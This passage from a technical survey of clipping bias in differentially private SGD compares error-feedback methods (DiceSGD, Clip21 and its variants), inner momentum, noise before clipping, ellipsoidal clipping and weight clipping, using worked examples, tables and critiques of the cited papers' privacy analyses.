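On seven image tasks, DP-PSAC beat automatic clipping by 0.06 to 0.56 points, and several of these gaps are within the variation between runs. On sentence classification, it was up to 0.6 points ahead on some tasks and up to 0.5 behind on another. In the search on Fashion-MNIST, the threshold itself mattered little when the learning rate was adjusted with it. Ordinary DP-SGD reached about 86% with C at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 4, using learning rates of 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. DP-PSAC's best result was 86.6%.

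A better weight function cannot remove the direction error altogether. To protect privacy, each example's weight must depend only on its own gradient, and the weighted gradient must stay within a fixed length. The average keeps its direction on every dataset only if all gradients get the same weight. That weight must be small enough for the longest gradient, which amounts to clipping at the longest length and adding the noise that threshold requires. Error feedback is meant to avoid this trade-off by storing what clipping removes and adding it back at later steps.

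## Can error feedback remove the bias?

Error feedback can move the fixed point of clipped training back to the true optimum. It keeps a running total of what clipping has cut off and adds part of it back at later steps. However, the available proofs require so much extra noise that a higher clipping threshold would work as well. Engineers first used error feedback in signal processing to cancel rounding errors, and later in distributed training to correct for compressed gradients.

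### DiceSGD, line by line

The main version for DP-SGD is DiceSGD, from Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD without Clipping Bias*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. It keeps a vector e, the stored error, which starts at zero. Each step runs three lines:

```
v      =  (1/B) · Σ_{i in S} clip(g_i, C₁)  +  clip(e, C₂)
θ_new  =  θ − η · (v + noise)
e_new  =  e + (1/B) · Σ_{i in S} g_i  −  v
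```

The line for v clips each example's gradient to length C₁, averages the results, and adds the stored error clipped to length C₂. The line for θ adds Gaussian noise to v and takes the step. The line for e adds the batch's unclipped average gradient to the stored error and subtracts v. The algorithm publishes θ and keeps v and e secret.

Ordinary error feedback would add e to each gradient before clipping it. One person's record could then change e and, through e, every clipped gradient in the batch. In a batch of 1,000 examples, the sum of the clipped gradients could change by as much as 2,000·C₁. Clipping e separately limits its effect on the step.

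Adding up the line for e over T steps shows why the method works:

```
sum of all v  =  sum of all batch gradients  −  e after T steps
```

Apart from the noise, the model has moved as far as unclipped steps along the same gradients would have taken it, less η times the error still in the store. If clipping makes the same error at every step, the stored error grows in the direction of the missing gradient and pushes the model that way.

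### Why the true gradient is zero at the fixed point

On average, training stops when neither θ nor the stored error e changes. θ stops changing when v averages zero, and e stops changing when the average gradient equals the average v, so the true gradient must also be zero. At that point e is minus the average clipped gradient, whose norm is at most C₁, so clipping e at C₂ leaves it unchanged if C₂ ≥ C₁.

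When x estimates the mean of −3, −3 and 9 and both clipping thresholds are 1, the clipped gradients at the optimum, x = 1, average 1/3. A stored error of −1/3 cancels this average, so x stays at 1. Without error feedback, x would drift to −2.5.

DiceSGD also moves out of regions where the clipped gradients cancel. For the numbers −3 and 3 with C = 1, plain clipped training that starts at x = 2 stays there. The table shows DiceSGD from the same starting point, with exact gradients, no noise, η = 0.1 and both clipping thresholds set to 1.

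| Step | x | Stored error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 23 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 24 | −0.29 | −0.2 |
| 50 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The store fills faster than a threshold of 1 lets it empty, so x overshoots the optimum at 0 before it settles there.

Zhang and colleagues also construct, for any clipping threshold C, a dataset on which plain clipping leaves a bias. Let K be C rounded up to a whole number, plus one. The dataset has K examples at −1 and one at K, and the loss is the Huber loss with gradients of length at most K. The optimum is 0. Clipping shortens the distant example's gradient to length C, so training stops where K(x + 1) = C, at x = C/K − 1. This is −0.95 for C = 0.1, −0.5 for C = 1 and −0.09 for C = 10. The paper gives the stopping point as K/(K + C), which has the wrong sign and, for large C, is much too far from the optimum.

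### What the convergence theorem assumes

The convergence theorem covers smooth losses, convex or not. It assumes that the true gradient is never longer than some G and that no example's gradient is more than b away from the true one. It also requires C₂ to be at least 3C₁ + b/B. With a suitable learning rate, a weighted average of the squared true gradient over T steps is then at most

```
2 · √( 2·L·F₀ · (2C₁² + 3C₂² + d·ν²) / T )
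```

Here ν is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged update, L is the smoothness constant, F₀ is the initial excess loss, and d is the number of parameters. Unlike the corresponding bound for plain clipping, this one has no term independent of T. At a fixed ε, though, ν² has to grow in proportion to T, so the floor due to noise remains.

### What the store costs in privacy

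A step of DP-SGD depends on the data only through the current batch and the published parameters, which are already private. A DiceSGD step also depends on e, which contains unclipped gradients from earlier batches with no noise added. A record drawn at step 10 can therefore still affect step 500 through e, even if it is not in the batch at step 500. Under the crudest bound, one record can change the clipped e by 2C₂, the maximum possible, at every step, whereas its own clipped gradient changes the average by only C₁/B.

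Zhang and colleagues prove a tighter bound by comparing the stores of two runs whose datasets differ in one record. Drawing that record widens the gap between the stores by at most 2G′/B. Here G′ = G + b − C₁ is the most that clipping can cut off one gradient. Each step then narrows the gap by the share of the store that it releases. For a sampling rate of at most 1/5, the noise must satisfy

```
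ν²  ≥  32 · T · (C₁² + 2m²) · ln(1/δ) / (N²ε²),     m = min(B·C₂, G′)
```

By the same accounting, plain DP-SGD would need this much noise if its clipping threshold were √(2C₁² + 4m²). With B = 1,000, both thresholds set to 1, and very large gradient norms, this equals 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues describe the extra noise as slight. Their appendix sets C₁ = C₂ and gets a factor of √3, but it takes m to be C₁, while their theorem allows m to reach B·C₁. The difference is large in their own CIFAR-10 experiment, which has 50,000 images, 150 steps and ε = 2. With thresholds of 1, the appendix formula gives noise of 0.004 per coordinate. If G′ is at least 1,000, the theorem requires noise of 3.3 per coordinate, and no network could learn under that much noise because the whole update before noise has length at most 2.

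The paper reports high accuracy in this experiment, so the runs must have used much less noise. The theorem supports the stated ε only if G′ is about as small as C₁, which is unlikely at a threshold of 0.1. The proof may be loose, so the actual privacy loss could still be lower than the theorem's bound.

Under these assumptions, the two theorems together imply that DiceSGD never needs less noise than plain DP-SGD with a threshold just above b, which already has no clipping bias near an optimum. If m = B·C₂, the convergence condition makes m at least b, so the equivalent DP-SGD threshold is at least 2b. If m = G′, the equivalent threshold is at least 1.15·(G + b) for every choice of C₁. DiceSGD's advantage is that B·C₂ is known, so the noise can be set without knowing b, but using B·C₂ can require far more noise.

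### Results on images and text

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-small, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, for three passes over the training data. They used a batch size of 1,000 and an Adam version of each method, and tried three learning rates. The stated privacy guarantee was ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001.

| Dataset | Threshold | Plain clipping | DiceSGD | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
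| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 94.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 79.0% | 86.3% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 78.9% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to describe restaurants from structured data, at ε = 8. DiceSGD scored 62.6 on BLEU, compared with 56.8 for plain clipping and 70.4 without privacy.

The apparently large gains are measured against weak plain-clipping baselines. Rehn and colleagues reached 83% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 2 with plain clipping and the smaller ViT-Tiny, though with different pretraining. Li and colleagues scored about 62 on the restaurant task with plain clipping at ε = 3, a stricter privacy budget. Given these baselines and the doubt about the noise level, the results are weak evidence that error feedback improves accuracy at equal privacy.

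Zhang and colleagues also varied C₁ from 0.1 to 100 and C₂ from C₁ to 30C₁. Small thresholds worked best, and C₂ = C₁ was usually the best choice, although the convergence theorem requires C₂ ≥ 3C₁.

### When each client clips what it sends

Other work applies error feedback to distributed training, in which clients, such as hospitals, each hold their own data. Each client computes one gradient over its local data, clips it and sends it to a server. Here the bias comes from differences between the clients' gradients.

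Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Clip21*, show how bad this bias can get with just two clients. Suppose one client's loss is 2x² and the other's is −x², so the average loss is ½x², which is lowest at x = 0. At any x above ½, the gradients, 4x and −2x, both exceed a clipping threshold of 1 in magnitude. Clipping turns them into 1 and −1, which cancel, so training stops. Because this happens at every x above ½, the model can get stuck at an arbitrarily high loss.

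Clip21 clips the change in a client's gradient instead of the gradient. Each client i keeps an estimate h_i, which the server can also track, and sends only the clipped difference:

```
message_i  =  clip(gradient_i − h_i)
h_i_new    =  h_i + message_i
```

The server moves the model along the average of the h_i. If a client's gradient did not change, each message would bring h_i closer to it by the threshold until the two were equal. For example, three clients could have gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −2), with a threshold of 1 and every h_i starting at zero.

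| Round | Average of the estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, −0.067) |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.133) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.133) |
| 4 | (1, 0.4) |
| 5 | (1.2, 0.667), the true average |

After k rounds at a threshold of 1, Clip21's estimate is the same as after one round of ordinary clipping at a threshold of k. The noise required for a fixed privacy budget is also the same. Splitting the budget over k rounds requires √k times as much noise in each, and adding up the k noisy messages multiplies the noise by √k again. The total is k times the noise of one round at a threshold of 1, which is what one round at a threshold of k needs. Clip21 can do better in training if gradients change slowly, because the differences it clips soon become short enough to fit under a small threshold.

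Without noise, and with each client using all its data at every step, Clip21 drives the squared gradient to zero at the rate 1/T, as ordinary gradient descent does. Khirirat and colleagues also analyse a private version, but only under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the excess loss and so rules out flat spots away from the optimum. Training then gets within a distance of the optimum that depends on the noise. Islamov, Horváth and colleagues (2025) dispute the private analysis in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback For Clipping with Fast Rates*, saying that Clip21 has no valid privacy guarantee.

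### Random batches bring the bias back

Islamov and colleagues also prove that Clip21 can fail when clients use random batches, even in an idealised version in which the client's true gradient at the current parameters replaces h_i before clipping. Each client's new estimate is then the true gradient plus the clipped batch noise. Suppose the batch noise is +4 with probability 1/5 and −1 with probability 4/5. Its mean is zero, but clipping it at 1 changes the mean to −0.6, so training settles where the true gradient is 0.6. In their simulation, adding more clients did not help.

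Clip21-SGD2M, the remedy from Islamov and colleagues, uses momentum twice. Each client averages its batch gradients over time before clipping the difference, which shrinks the batch noise until it falls below the clipping threshold. The server adds only a fraction of each noisy message to its running estimate, because the privacy noise would otherwise accumulate there. Islamov and colleagues prove convergence for smooth losses without bounding the gradient norms or how much the clients differ, but they assume that very large batch noise is extremely rare.

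Shulgin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), describes a related method, α-NormEC. It replaces clipping in this scheme with smoothed normalisation, which rescales each difference to a length below 1. Shulgin presents it as the first private distributed method with a convergence proof under standard assumptions, meaning a smooth loss and no limit on gradient length. Islamov and colleagues point out that the proof needs exact local gradients and careful initial estimates, and that random batches can make this method fail too.

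| Method | Local gradients | Guarantee with privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clip21 | exact | only under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and disputed |
| α-NormEC | exact | yes, with careful initial estimates |
| Clip21-SGD2M | random batches | yes, with high probability |

### Protecting a message or an example

In DP-SGD, one trusted party sees every gradient and adds noise once, to the sum. The guarantee protects each example from anyone who sees the model. The private methods in the table use local differential privacy, in which each client adds noise before it sends anything, which also limits what the server can learn from a message. With 100 clients adding independent noise, the standard deviation of the noise in the average is a tenth of one client's. If a trusted party added the same noise once to the sum, it would be a hundredth.

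A client such as a hospital also clips one vector that summarises all its data. The noise therefore has to hide a change of up to twice the threshold, whether one patient's record changes or all of them do. This protects the hospital's records as a group, but it requires more noise than protecting a single record would if the hospital clipped each patient's gradient separately.

Sampling does not reduce the required noise either, because the estimates and momentum on each client retain information from earlier rounds and the usual proof of privacy amplification fails. At a sampling rate of 0.01, Clip21-SGD2M needs roughly a hundred times more noise than plain clipped SGD. Its convergence bound is proportional to √d/(√n·ε) for d parameters and n clients when this ratio is above 1. At ε = 1, a model with a million parameters would need about a million clients to bring the ratio down to 1.

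Islamov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 25 clients and ε from 3 to 27. It performed slightly better than plain clipping on a fully connected network and about the same on a convolutional one.

Treating every example as a client in Clip21 is impractical because it requires storing a vector for each one. With 50,000 examples and a million parameters, these vectors take up about 200 gigabytes. DiceSGD avoids this by storing one vector for the whole dataset.

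### The limit on any private method

Kamath and colleagues prove how much error a private method must accept in return for low bias. Suppose that a procedure estimates the mean of any distribution with variance at most 1 from n samples. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with δ above zero and at most ε²/200, and its bias is never more than β, which is at most 0.01. Then its worst-case expected squared error is at least

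```
const · min( 1/(n²ε²β²),  1/(n²·ε·√δ) )
```

For n = 1,000, ε = 1, β = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this limit is 0.01 times the constant, while the ordinary sampling error is at most 0.001. When δ is this small, clipping the samples to a suitable range and adding noise reaches the limit up to a constant factor, so no other method can do better by more than that factor.

In the proof, when the true mean rises by 1, an unbiased estimator's average output must also rise by 1, so the output has to depend on the data. Differential privacy makes the output almost independent of each single sample. The n small dependences must still add up to 1, which is possible only if the output varies widely.

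The trade-off is milder when the data have thinner tails. If the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is also at most 1, halving the bias multiplies the error due to privacy by about 1.6 instead of 4. If the data lie in a known interval, clipping to that interval doesn't change them, so the noisy mean is unbiased.

Symmetric distributions are the other exception. Clipping to an interval centred on the mean would cause no bias, but the mean is unknown. Kamath and colleagues construct an unbiased estimator for this case that is nearly as accurate as the biased ones. It relies on the same cancellation as Chen and colleagues' symmetry theorem. When δ = 0, no private estimator can be unbiased and have finite expected error, even for normally distributed data.

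Error feedback does not contradict the theorem. A single DiceSGD step still gives a biased estimate of the gradient, and the errors cancel only over many steps, each of which uses some of the privacy budget. The theorem applies to the whole run when the loss is half the squared distance to each data point, because the trained parameter is then an estimate of the mean. The run can have low bias because its noise grows with m, which is how much of one person's gradient can get through the store. DiceSGD's assumptions also limit gradient length, which for this loss confines the data to an interval, where the theorem allows unbiased estimates.

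### Is it worth using with a small threshold?

With plain clipping, once C is below the norm of the shortest gradient, lowering it further doesn't change the error in direction. With DiceSGD, the optimum remains a fixed point even when C₁ is tiny, provided that C₂ is at least as large. This would help most on lopsided data and on very large datasets, where noise shrinks as N grows but clipping bias does not. However, raising the threshold in plain clipping has the same advantage on large datasets and doesn't require a hidden store of clipping error.

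Plain clipping remains the default. In 2025, Islamov and colleagues still called it "the method of choice in private training". One reason is probably that DiceSGD needs three times the memory. Its stored error must also stay secret, so nobody can publish a checkpoint that includes it. Standard privacy accounting does not cover the stored error, and the special analysis that does requires much more noise. The possible gain is also often small, because on easy tasks a tiny clipping threshold does almost as well as a tuned one. On harder tasks, nobody has yet shown that error feedback does better than a tuned threshold at the same proven ε.

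## Can gradients be changed so that clipping does less damage?

Averaging several gradients of the same example before clipping can reduce the bias without extra privacy noise, but it multiplies the computing time and removes only the part of the gradient that varies between evaluations. Other methods add noise before clipping, clip to an ellipsoid instead of a sphere, or limit the network's weights so that no gradient can exceed the clipping threshold. Each of these either leaves much of the bias or removes it but weakens the signal or restricts the model.

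### Where the direction error comes from

Clipping multiplies each gradient g_i by a weight λ_i = min(1, C/‖g_i‖). Bhusal, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon*, split the clipped average into two parts:

```
clipped average  =  λ̄ · (true average)  +  R

R  =  average of (λ_i − λ̄) · (g_i − true average)
```

Here λ̄ is the average weight. The first part only shortens the true average, so any change of direction comes from R, the covariance between the weights and the gradients. The length of R is at most the standard deviation of the weights times the gradient spread s.

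In the three-gradient example with C = 1, the average weight is 0.567. The first part is (0.68, 0.378), and R is (−0.28, −0.444), which has length 0.53. The limit is 0.93.

R is zero if all the clipping weights are equal or all the gradients are equal. Averaging before clipping makes the gradients more alike, and adding noise before clipping makes the weights more alike. A network with a known limit on its gradients needs no clipping, so every clipping weight is 1.

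### Why a larger batch does not help

In *A Theory to Instruct Differentially-Private Learning via Clipping Bias Reduction*, Xiao, Xiang and colleagues (2023) attribute the bias to the spread, s, of the gradients before clipping. They prove that if every per-example gradient is rescaled to length 1, the smallest true gradient norm over T steps is at most 15s plus a term that shrinks as T grows, so reducing s lowers the upper bound on the bias. This result agrees with the bound of Koloskova and colleagues for small thresholds.

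They also measured the damage without privacy noise. Without clipping, a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 reached 100% training accuracy within 250 passes through the data. With clipping at C = 1, it reached only 76.2% after 1,000 passes. On CIFAR-10, clipping also made the gradients longer on average and widened the gap between short and long ones during training.

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging the batch, so a larger batch does not reduce the spread of the gradients being clipped. Bhusal and colleagues' error bound has one term for the random choice of examples, which shrinks as 1/√B for batch size B, and one for unequal clipping weights, which does not shrink as B grows.

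Averaging per-example gradients in small groups of p before clipping reduces the spread by a factor of √p. In noiseless runs on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that groups of four almost closed the gap to unclipped training. But grouping requires more noise for the same privacy. One record can change its group's clipped average by 2C, and there are p times fewer groups to average over, so one record can move the estimate by 2pC/B instead of C/B. For groups of ten, the noise has to be 20 times as large, while the spread falls only by a factor of 3.2. At ε = 4, grouping gave no improvement.

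To avoid this cost, the gradients averaged before clipping must all come from the same record.

### Averaging over past models

Extra gradients for the same example can come from earlier models in training. Xiao and colleagues use these gradients in a method they call inner momentum.

1. Store the last K versions of the parameters.
2. For each example in the batch, compute its gradient at the current parameters and at each stored version.
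3. Take a weighted average of these gradients, with smaller weights for older versions.
4. Clip the average to length C, then add up the batch and add noise as usual.

The stored versions of the model are outputs of earlier private steps, so reusing them does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Each example still contributes one vector of length at most C, and σ stays the same. Ordinary momentum averages the noisy batch gradients after clipping, so it cannot undo the clipping bias.

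The benefit depends on how an example's deviation from the true gradient changes from step to step. If the deviations at different steps are independent, averaging cancels them. *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering* (2025) makes this assumption, and its lemma says that averaging over k steps with decay β divides the squared spread by

```
(1 + β)(1 − β^k) / ( (1 − β)(1 + β^k) )
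```

up to a constant, if the learning rate is small enough that the old gradients are not out of date. For β = 0.9 and k = 5 this is 4.9, close to the maximum of 5. The method then also filters the noisy gradients over time to reduce the privacy noise.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same example tends to pull the same way at every step. Bhusal and colleagues allow for this with a correlation c between an example's deviations at different steps. Averaging then multiplies their upper bound on R by

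```
c + (1 − c) · S
```

where S is the sum of the squared averaging weights. With four past models, each weighted half as much as the next newer one, S is 0.35. The factor is 0.68 for c = 0.5 and 0.94 for c = 0.9.

If the parameters have stopped moving and each example's gradient depends only on the parameters, then an example's gradients at all the stored versions are identical, and averaging them changes nothing. For the numbers −3, −3 and 9 with C = 1, the fixed point therefore stays at −2.5 with inner momentum. Inner momentum can help only if an example's gradients vary, for instance because noise keeps moving the parameters or because the network uses dropout, which switches off random units at each evaluation.

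Xiao and colleagues measured the deviations on CIFAR-10 and found that they partly cancel over four or eight steps. Their accuracy results are weak evidence about inner momentum, however, because neither comparison tested it alone. One added inner and ordinary momentum together. The other, in the table below, also changed the network by moving the normalisation layers, replacing the activation function and standardising the weights.

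| CIFAR-10 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, ordinary momentum only | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Changed network, inner and ordinary momentum | 71.5% | 74.5% |

In these runs, the two past models had weights of 0.08 and 0.0064, relative to 1 for the current one. Even if the deviations were independent, these weights would reduce the spread by only about 8%. The changes to the network roughly halved the spread, so they probably account for nearly all of the gain. They need no extra gradients or noise.

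### A cleaner test, with Muon

Bhusal and colleagues trained the same network with and without inner momentum. They used Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and replaces the averaged gradient with a nearly orthogonal matrix. This step discards most of the information about size but keeps the directions, so Muon should be especially sensitive to errors in direction.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on two tasks that turn structured data into text (E2E, about restaurants, and DART, on mixed topics) and averaged BLEU scores over three random seeds.

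| Task | ε | Muon | Muon with inner momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| E2E | 8 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| DART | 1 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| DART | 8 | 37.4 | 38.0 |

Inner momentum did better for every seed, on both tasks and at all four privacy levels tested. The gains were modest, and the largest, on E2E at ε = 1, was about as large as the variation between seeds. The method with inner momentum also had more settings to tune.

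It is less clear that Muon's sensitivity explains the gains. In one test at ε = 4, inner momentum raised BLEU by 0.1 when used only on the Muon matrices, by 0.7 when used only on the remaining parameters, which a version of Adam updates, and by 1.6 when used on both. Using it on both may help more because the clipping weight depends on the length of the whole gradient, so smoothing one group leaves the other group's fluctuations in the weight.

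Direct measurements of the clipping error were also mixed. With four past models, R relative to the shortened average fell by 25% to 46%, depending on the stage of training. The error in the directions that Muon uses fell by only 2.4% to 3.7%, perhaps because much of it came from the random choice of examples.

Inner momentum takes considerably more time and memory. On E2E, ten passes took 37 minutes without it, 59 with one past model and 124 with four, and peak memory rose from 27 to 50 gigabytes. One past model gave nearly all of the benefit, with a validation BLEU of 67.8 for both one and four, against 67.0 for none.

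### Averaging over altered copies

For images, De and colleagues get several gradients from one example more directly. They make several altered copies of each photograph, for example by shifting or mirroring it, average the gradients over the copies, and clip that average. The noise again stays the same because all the copies come from one record.

This removes the part of the deviation that depends on how the photograph was cropped, but not the part that depends on its content. A rare kind of image still has a long gradient on average, and clipping still reduces its weight.

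Xiao and colleagues added this to their changed network. At ε = 8, sixteen copies raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.6% to 90.1% on photographs of house numbers. At ε = 4, the gain on CIFAR-10 was under one point. In a separate test, 32 copies did no better than 8 or 16, and training was slower in the first passes because the altered images are harder to learn. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needs enough capacity to fit the altered images, and note that De and colleagues' larger network gained more.

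Each copy needs its own gradient, so sixteen copies require sixteen times as many gradients per step. Memory use need not grow, because a program can process the copies one at a time.

### Adding noise before clipping

Chen and colleagues propose adding a separate draw of Gaussian noise, with standard deviation k in each coordinate, to each example's gradient before clipping it. This noise does not protect privacy by itself, and DP-SGD still adds its usual noise after clipping.

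Adding Gaussian noise to each example's gradient before clipping makes the gradients more symmetric around the true average, and symmetric deviations cannot make the clipped average point against the true one. Each example's total deviation becomes its own deviation, of scale s, plus noise of scale k. When k is much larger than s, this sum is distributed almost like the noise alone, which is symmetric. The examples' own deviations average to zero, so their first-order effect on the distribution cancels and only a second-order effect remains. The difference from a Gaussian, and with it this bound on the bias, therefore falls in proportion to s²/k², so doubling k quarters the bound.

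For the numbers −3, −3 and 9, with C = 1, the fixed point moves towards the optimum at 1 as k grows. The last column shows how much the average clipped gradient changes per unit of distance from the fixed point, which is the strength of the pull back towards it.

| k | Fixed point | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.94 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The privacy noise is the same in every row, so a weaker pull lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. Raising C to 9 would eliminate the bias. The pull would be 1 and the noise nine times as large, giving a ratio of 0.11 compared with 0.07 at k = 10, so a higher threshold is the better choice on this dataset.

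The same comparison holds in models with many parameters. With d parameters, the added noise vector has length close to k√d and is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Averaged over the added noise, the clipped gradient is then approximately

```
C · g / √( ‖g‖² + k²d )
```

If the noise added before clipping, which has length about k√d, is much longer than every gradient, all examples get nearly the same weight. Suppose the three gradients, of lengths 5, 0.6 and 2, belong to a large model and the added noise has length 10. The direction error then falls from 39° to 3°, but the length of the clipped average shrinks from 0.41 to 0.12 while the privacy noise stays the same. Ordinary clipping at a threshold of 10 would give no direction error and, after rescaling to the same privacy noise, a clipped average of length 0.14.

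Chen and colleagues' theorem gives no useful guarantee for large networks. The guaranteed progress is proportional to the probability that the added noise vector is shorter than C/4. With a million parameters, that probability is negligible unless k, the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate, is below about C/4,000. But the bias is small only if k is well above the gradient spread s. Both conditions hold only if C is thousands of times s, and clipping then does almost nothing.

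Adding noise before clipping brought DP-SGD to the optimum on the three test problems where plain DP-SGD had settled away from it. The paper does not test this method on a neural network.

### Changing the shape of the clipping region

Ordinary clipping confines gradients to a ball of radius C, even though some parameters usually have much larger gradients than others. Xu and colleagues clip to an ellipsoid instead, measuring length as √(gᵀGg), where G is a matrix that gives less weight to the directions in which gradients tend to be large.

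They prove that the clipping bias, measured with the same matrix, is at most

```
trace(G·F) / C
```

where F is the average of g·gᵀ over the examples. With G equal to the identity matrix, this is the mean squared gradient length divided by C. Making G smaller lowers the bound but increases the noise, so they hold the total noise fixed and minimise the bound. The best G is proportional to F^(−½).

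If a model has two parameters whose gradients have root mean square sizes of 10 and 0.1, the bound falls from 100 to 51 at C = 1. The reduction is largest when a few parameters account for most of the gradient's length, and there is none when all parameters have gradients of similar size.

Estimating F from the per-example gradients would use privacy budget. Xu and colleagues instead keep a running average of the square of each coordinate of the noisy batch gradient, which is already private. They use only the diagonal of G, so the geometry takes about as much memory as one or two copies of the model. If ν² is the average noise variance per coordinate, their running average ṽ is approximately

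```
ṽ  =  v + (ν²/λ) · √v
```

where v is the value without noise and λ is the average of √v over the coordinates. Solving this quadratic equation removes the known contribution of the noise.

In this estimate, F is the mean of the squared per-example gradients, but v measures the square of their mean plus a small sampling term. In a coordinate where examples strongly disagree, the individual gradients are large but their mean is small. The method then treats the coordinate as if its gradients were small and clips it harder.

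Even with the exact second moments, a smaller upper bound on the bias does not guarantee a smaller bias. For the three gradients and a diagonal G, the bound falls from 9.8 to 9.5, but the bias rises from 1.09 to 1.10 and the direction error grows from 39° to 42°. With a single parameter, the constraint on the noise forces G = 1, so the method is ordinary clipping and leaves the fixed point for −3, −3 and 9 at −2.5.

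The convergence theorem has a bias term that does not shrink with more steps. When the root mean square gradient length in the new geometry is C/2 or more, this term is at least as large as the squared length of the true gradient, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary clipping, automatic clipping and DP-PSAC on nine tasks, with five runs each, and it had the highest average accuracy on all nine. The gain over ordinary clipping was 1.3 points on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet (60.9% to 62.2% at ε = 8), and between 0.06 and 0.5 points on the others. Most of these smaller gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Xu and colleagues took the settings from earlier papers and did not report tuning the threshold for each task, so the gain over a well-tuned threshold may be smaller.

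GeoClip, a 2025 method by Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, also estimates an ellipsoid from already private gradients. According to Xu and colleagues, it chooses the shape that minimises the noise, whereas their own method minimises the bound on the bias. They did not compare the two in experiments because GeoClip's published code estimates the full covariance matrix, which for a million parameters has 10¹² entries and takes up about four terabytes.

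### Limiting the weights instead of the gradients

The early private methods needed no clipping because the form of the loss limited every gradient. Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, bring this back for neural networks. If no layer can stretch its input by more than a known factor, then multiplying the factors gives a limit on the gradient:

```
gradient length in layer k  ≤  A · w_{k+1} · … · w_K · X_k
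```

A is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, w_j is the largest factor by which layer j can stretch its input, and X_k is the greatest length of the input to layer k. After each step, the algorithm scales down any layer whose weight norm exceeds a set limit. The weights are the output of a private step, so computing the w_j from them uses no additional privacy budget. When the weight norms are below the limit, the bound is smaller and the algorithm adds less noise.

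The average gradient then has no clipping bias. Barczewski and Ramon prove that if the algorithm converges without noise, it converges to a local optimum among the models that satisfy the weight limit. The best model overall may exceed this limit, but an engineer can check whether the trained weights have reached it. The bias from gradient clipping is harder to detect in a finished model.

Barczewski and Ramon also measured the bias of ordinary clipping on census data and student dropout data, using networks with at most about 2,000 parameters. At each stage of training, they averaged the gradients of 500 examples with and without clipping. As training went on, the clipped average shrank towards zero and moved further from the true average, as happens near a wrong fixed point. This evidence is direct, but it comes from only two small problems.

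The noise depends on the largest gradient that the weights permit, however short the actual gradients are. For softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, A is √2. With inputs of length 1 and two later layers that can each double their input, the limit is 5.7. With ten such layers it is about 1,450, so the weights in a deep network have to stay small.

The definition of X_k may also weaken the privacy guarantee. Barczewski and Ramon define it as the greatest input length in the batch and bound the sensitivity of the gradients after dividing by it. If the program divides every gradient by this maximum, adding one record with an input twice as long as the rest would halve every other record's contribution, and the sum could change by far more than one record's share. A fixed public limit on input length would avoid the problem. Béthune, Massena and colleagues set such a limit in their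 2023 work on Lipschitz networks, whose layers stretch the distance between inputs by at most a fixed factor, but Barczewski and Ramon say the limit made those networks less accurate.

On seven tabular datasets, weight clipping beat ordinary DP-SGD at similar ε by between 0.7 points (83.1% against 82.4% on the census data) and 5.6 points (81.9% against 76.3% on the student data). Forcing the weights to have exactly the maximum norm, as some Lipschitz networks do, was worse than ordinary DP-SGD on all seven. Weight clipping also beat earlier DP-SGD results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Barczewski and Ramon tuned the thresholds of both methods on the tabular data and did not count the privacy loss from tuning.

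Training was faster than with DP-SGD, especially for large batches, because the method does not need to clip each example's gradient. However, it covers only feed-forward networks with a loss whose slope is bounded, which excludes squared error on unbounded data, and it requires a modified normalisation layer.

### Costs side by side

| Method | Extra computation | Extra memory | Privacy noise | Remaining bias |
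|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner momentum | one gradient per example for each past model | one copy of the parameters for each past model | unchanged | unchanged where an example's gradient is the same at every step |
| Averaging altered copies | one gradient per copy | little | unchanged | the part that comes from the example itself |
| Noise before clipping | one random vector per example | little | unchanged, but the signal shrinks | falls as the added noise grows |
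| Curvature-aware clipping | small | one or two vectors the size of the model | same total, spread unevenly | often nearly unchanged |
| Weight clipping | layer norms, but no per-example clipping | little | set by the worst case | none from clipping, but the weight limit can exclude the best model |

Combining some of these methods has given uneven results. Xu and colleagues added curvature-aware clipping to two methods that reduce the effect of privacy noise, and accuracy on ImageNette rose by about two points in each case. Adding curvature-aware clipping to inner momentum slightly lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. They suggest that inner momentum strengthens the signal in coordinates with small gradients, which curvature-aware clipping then shrinks.
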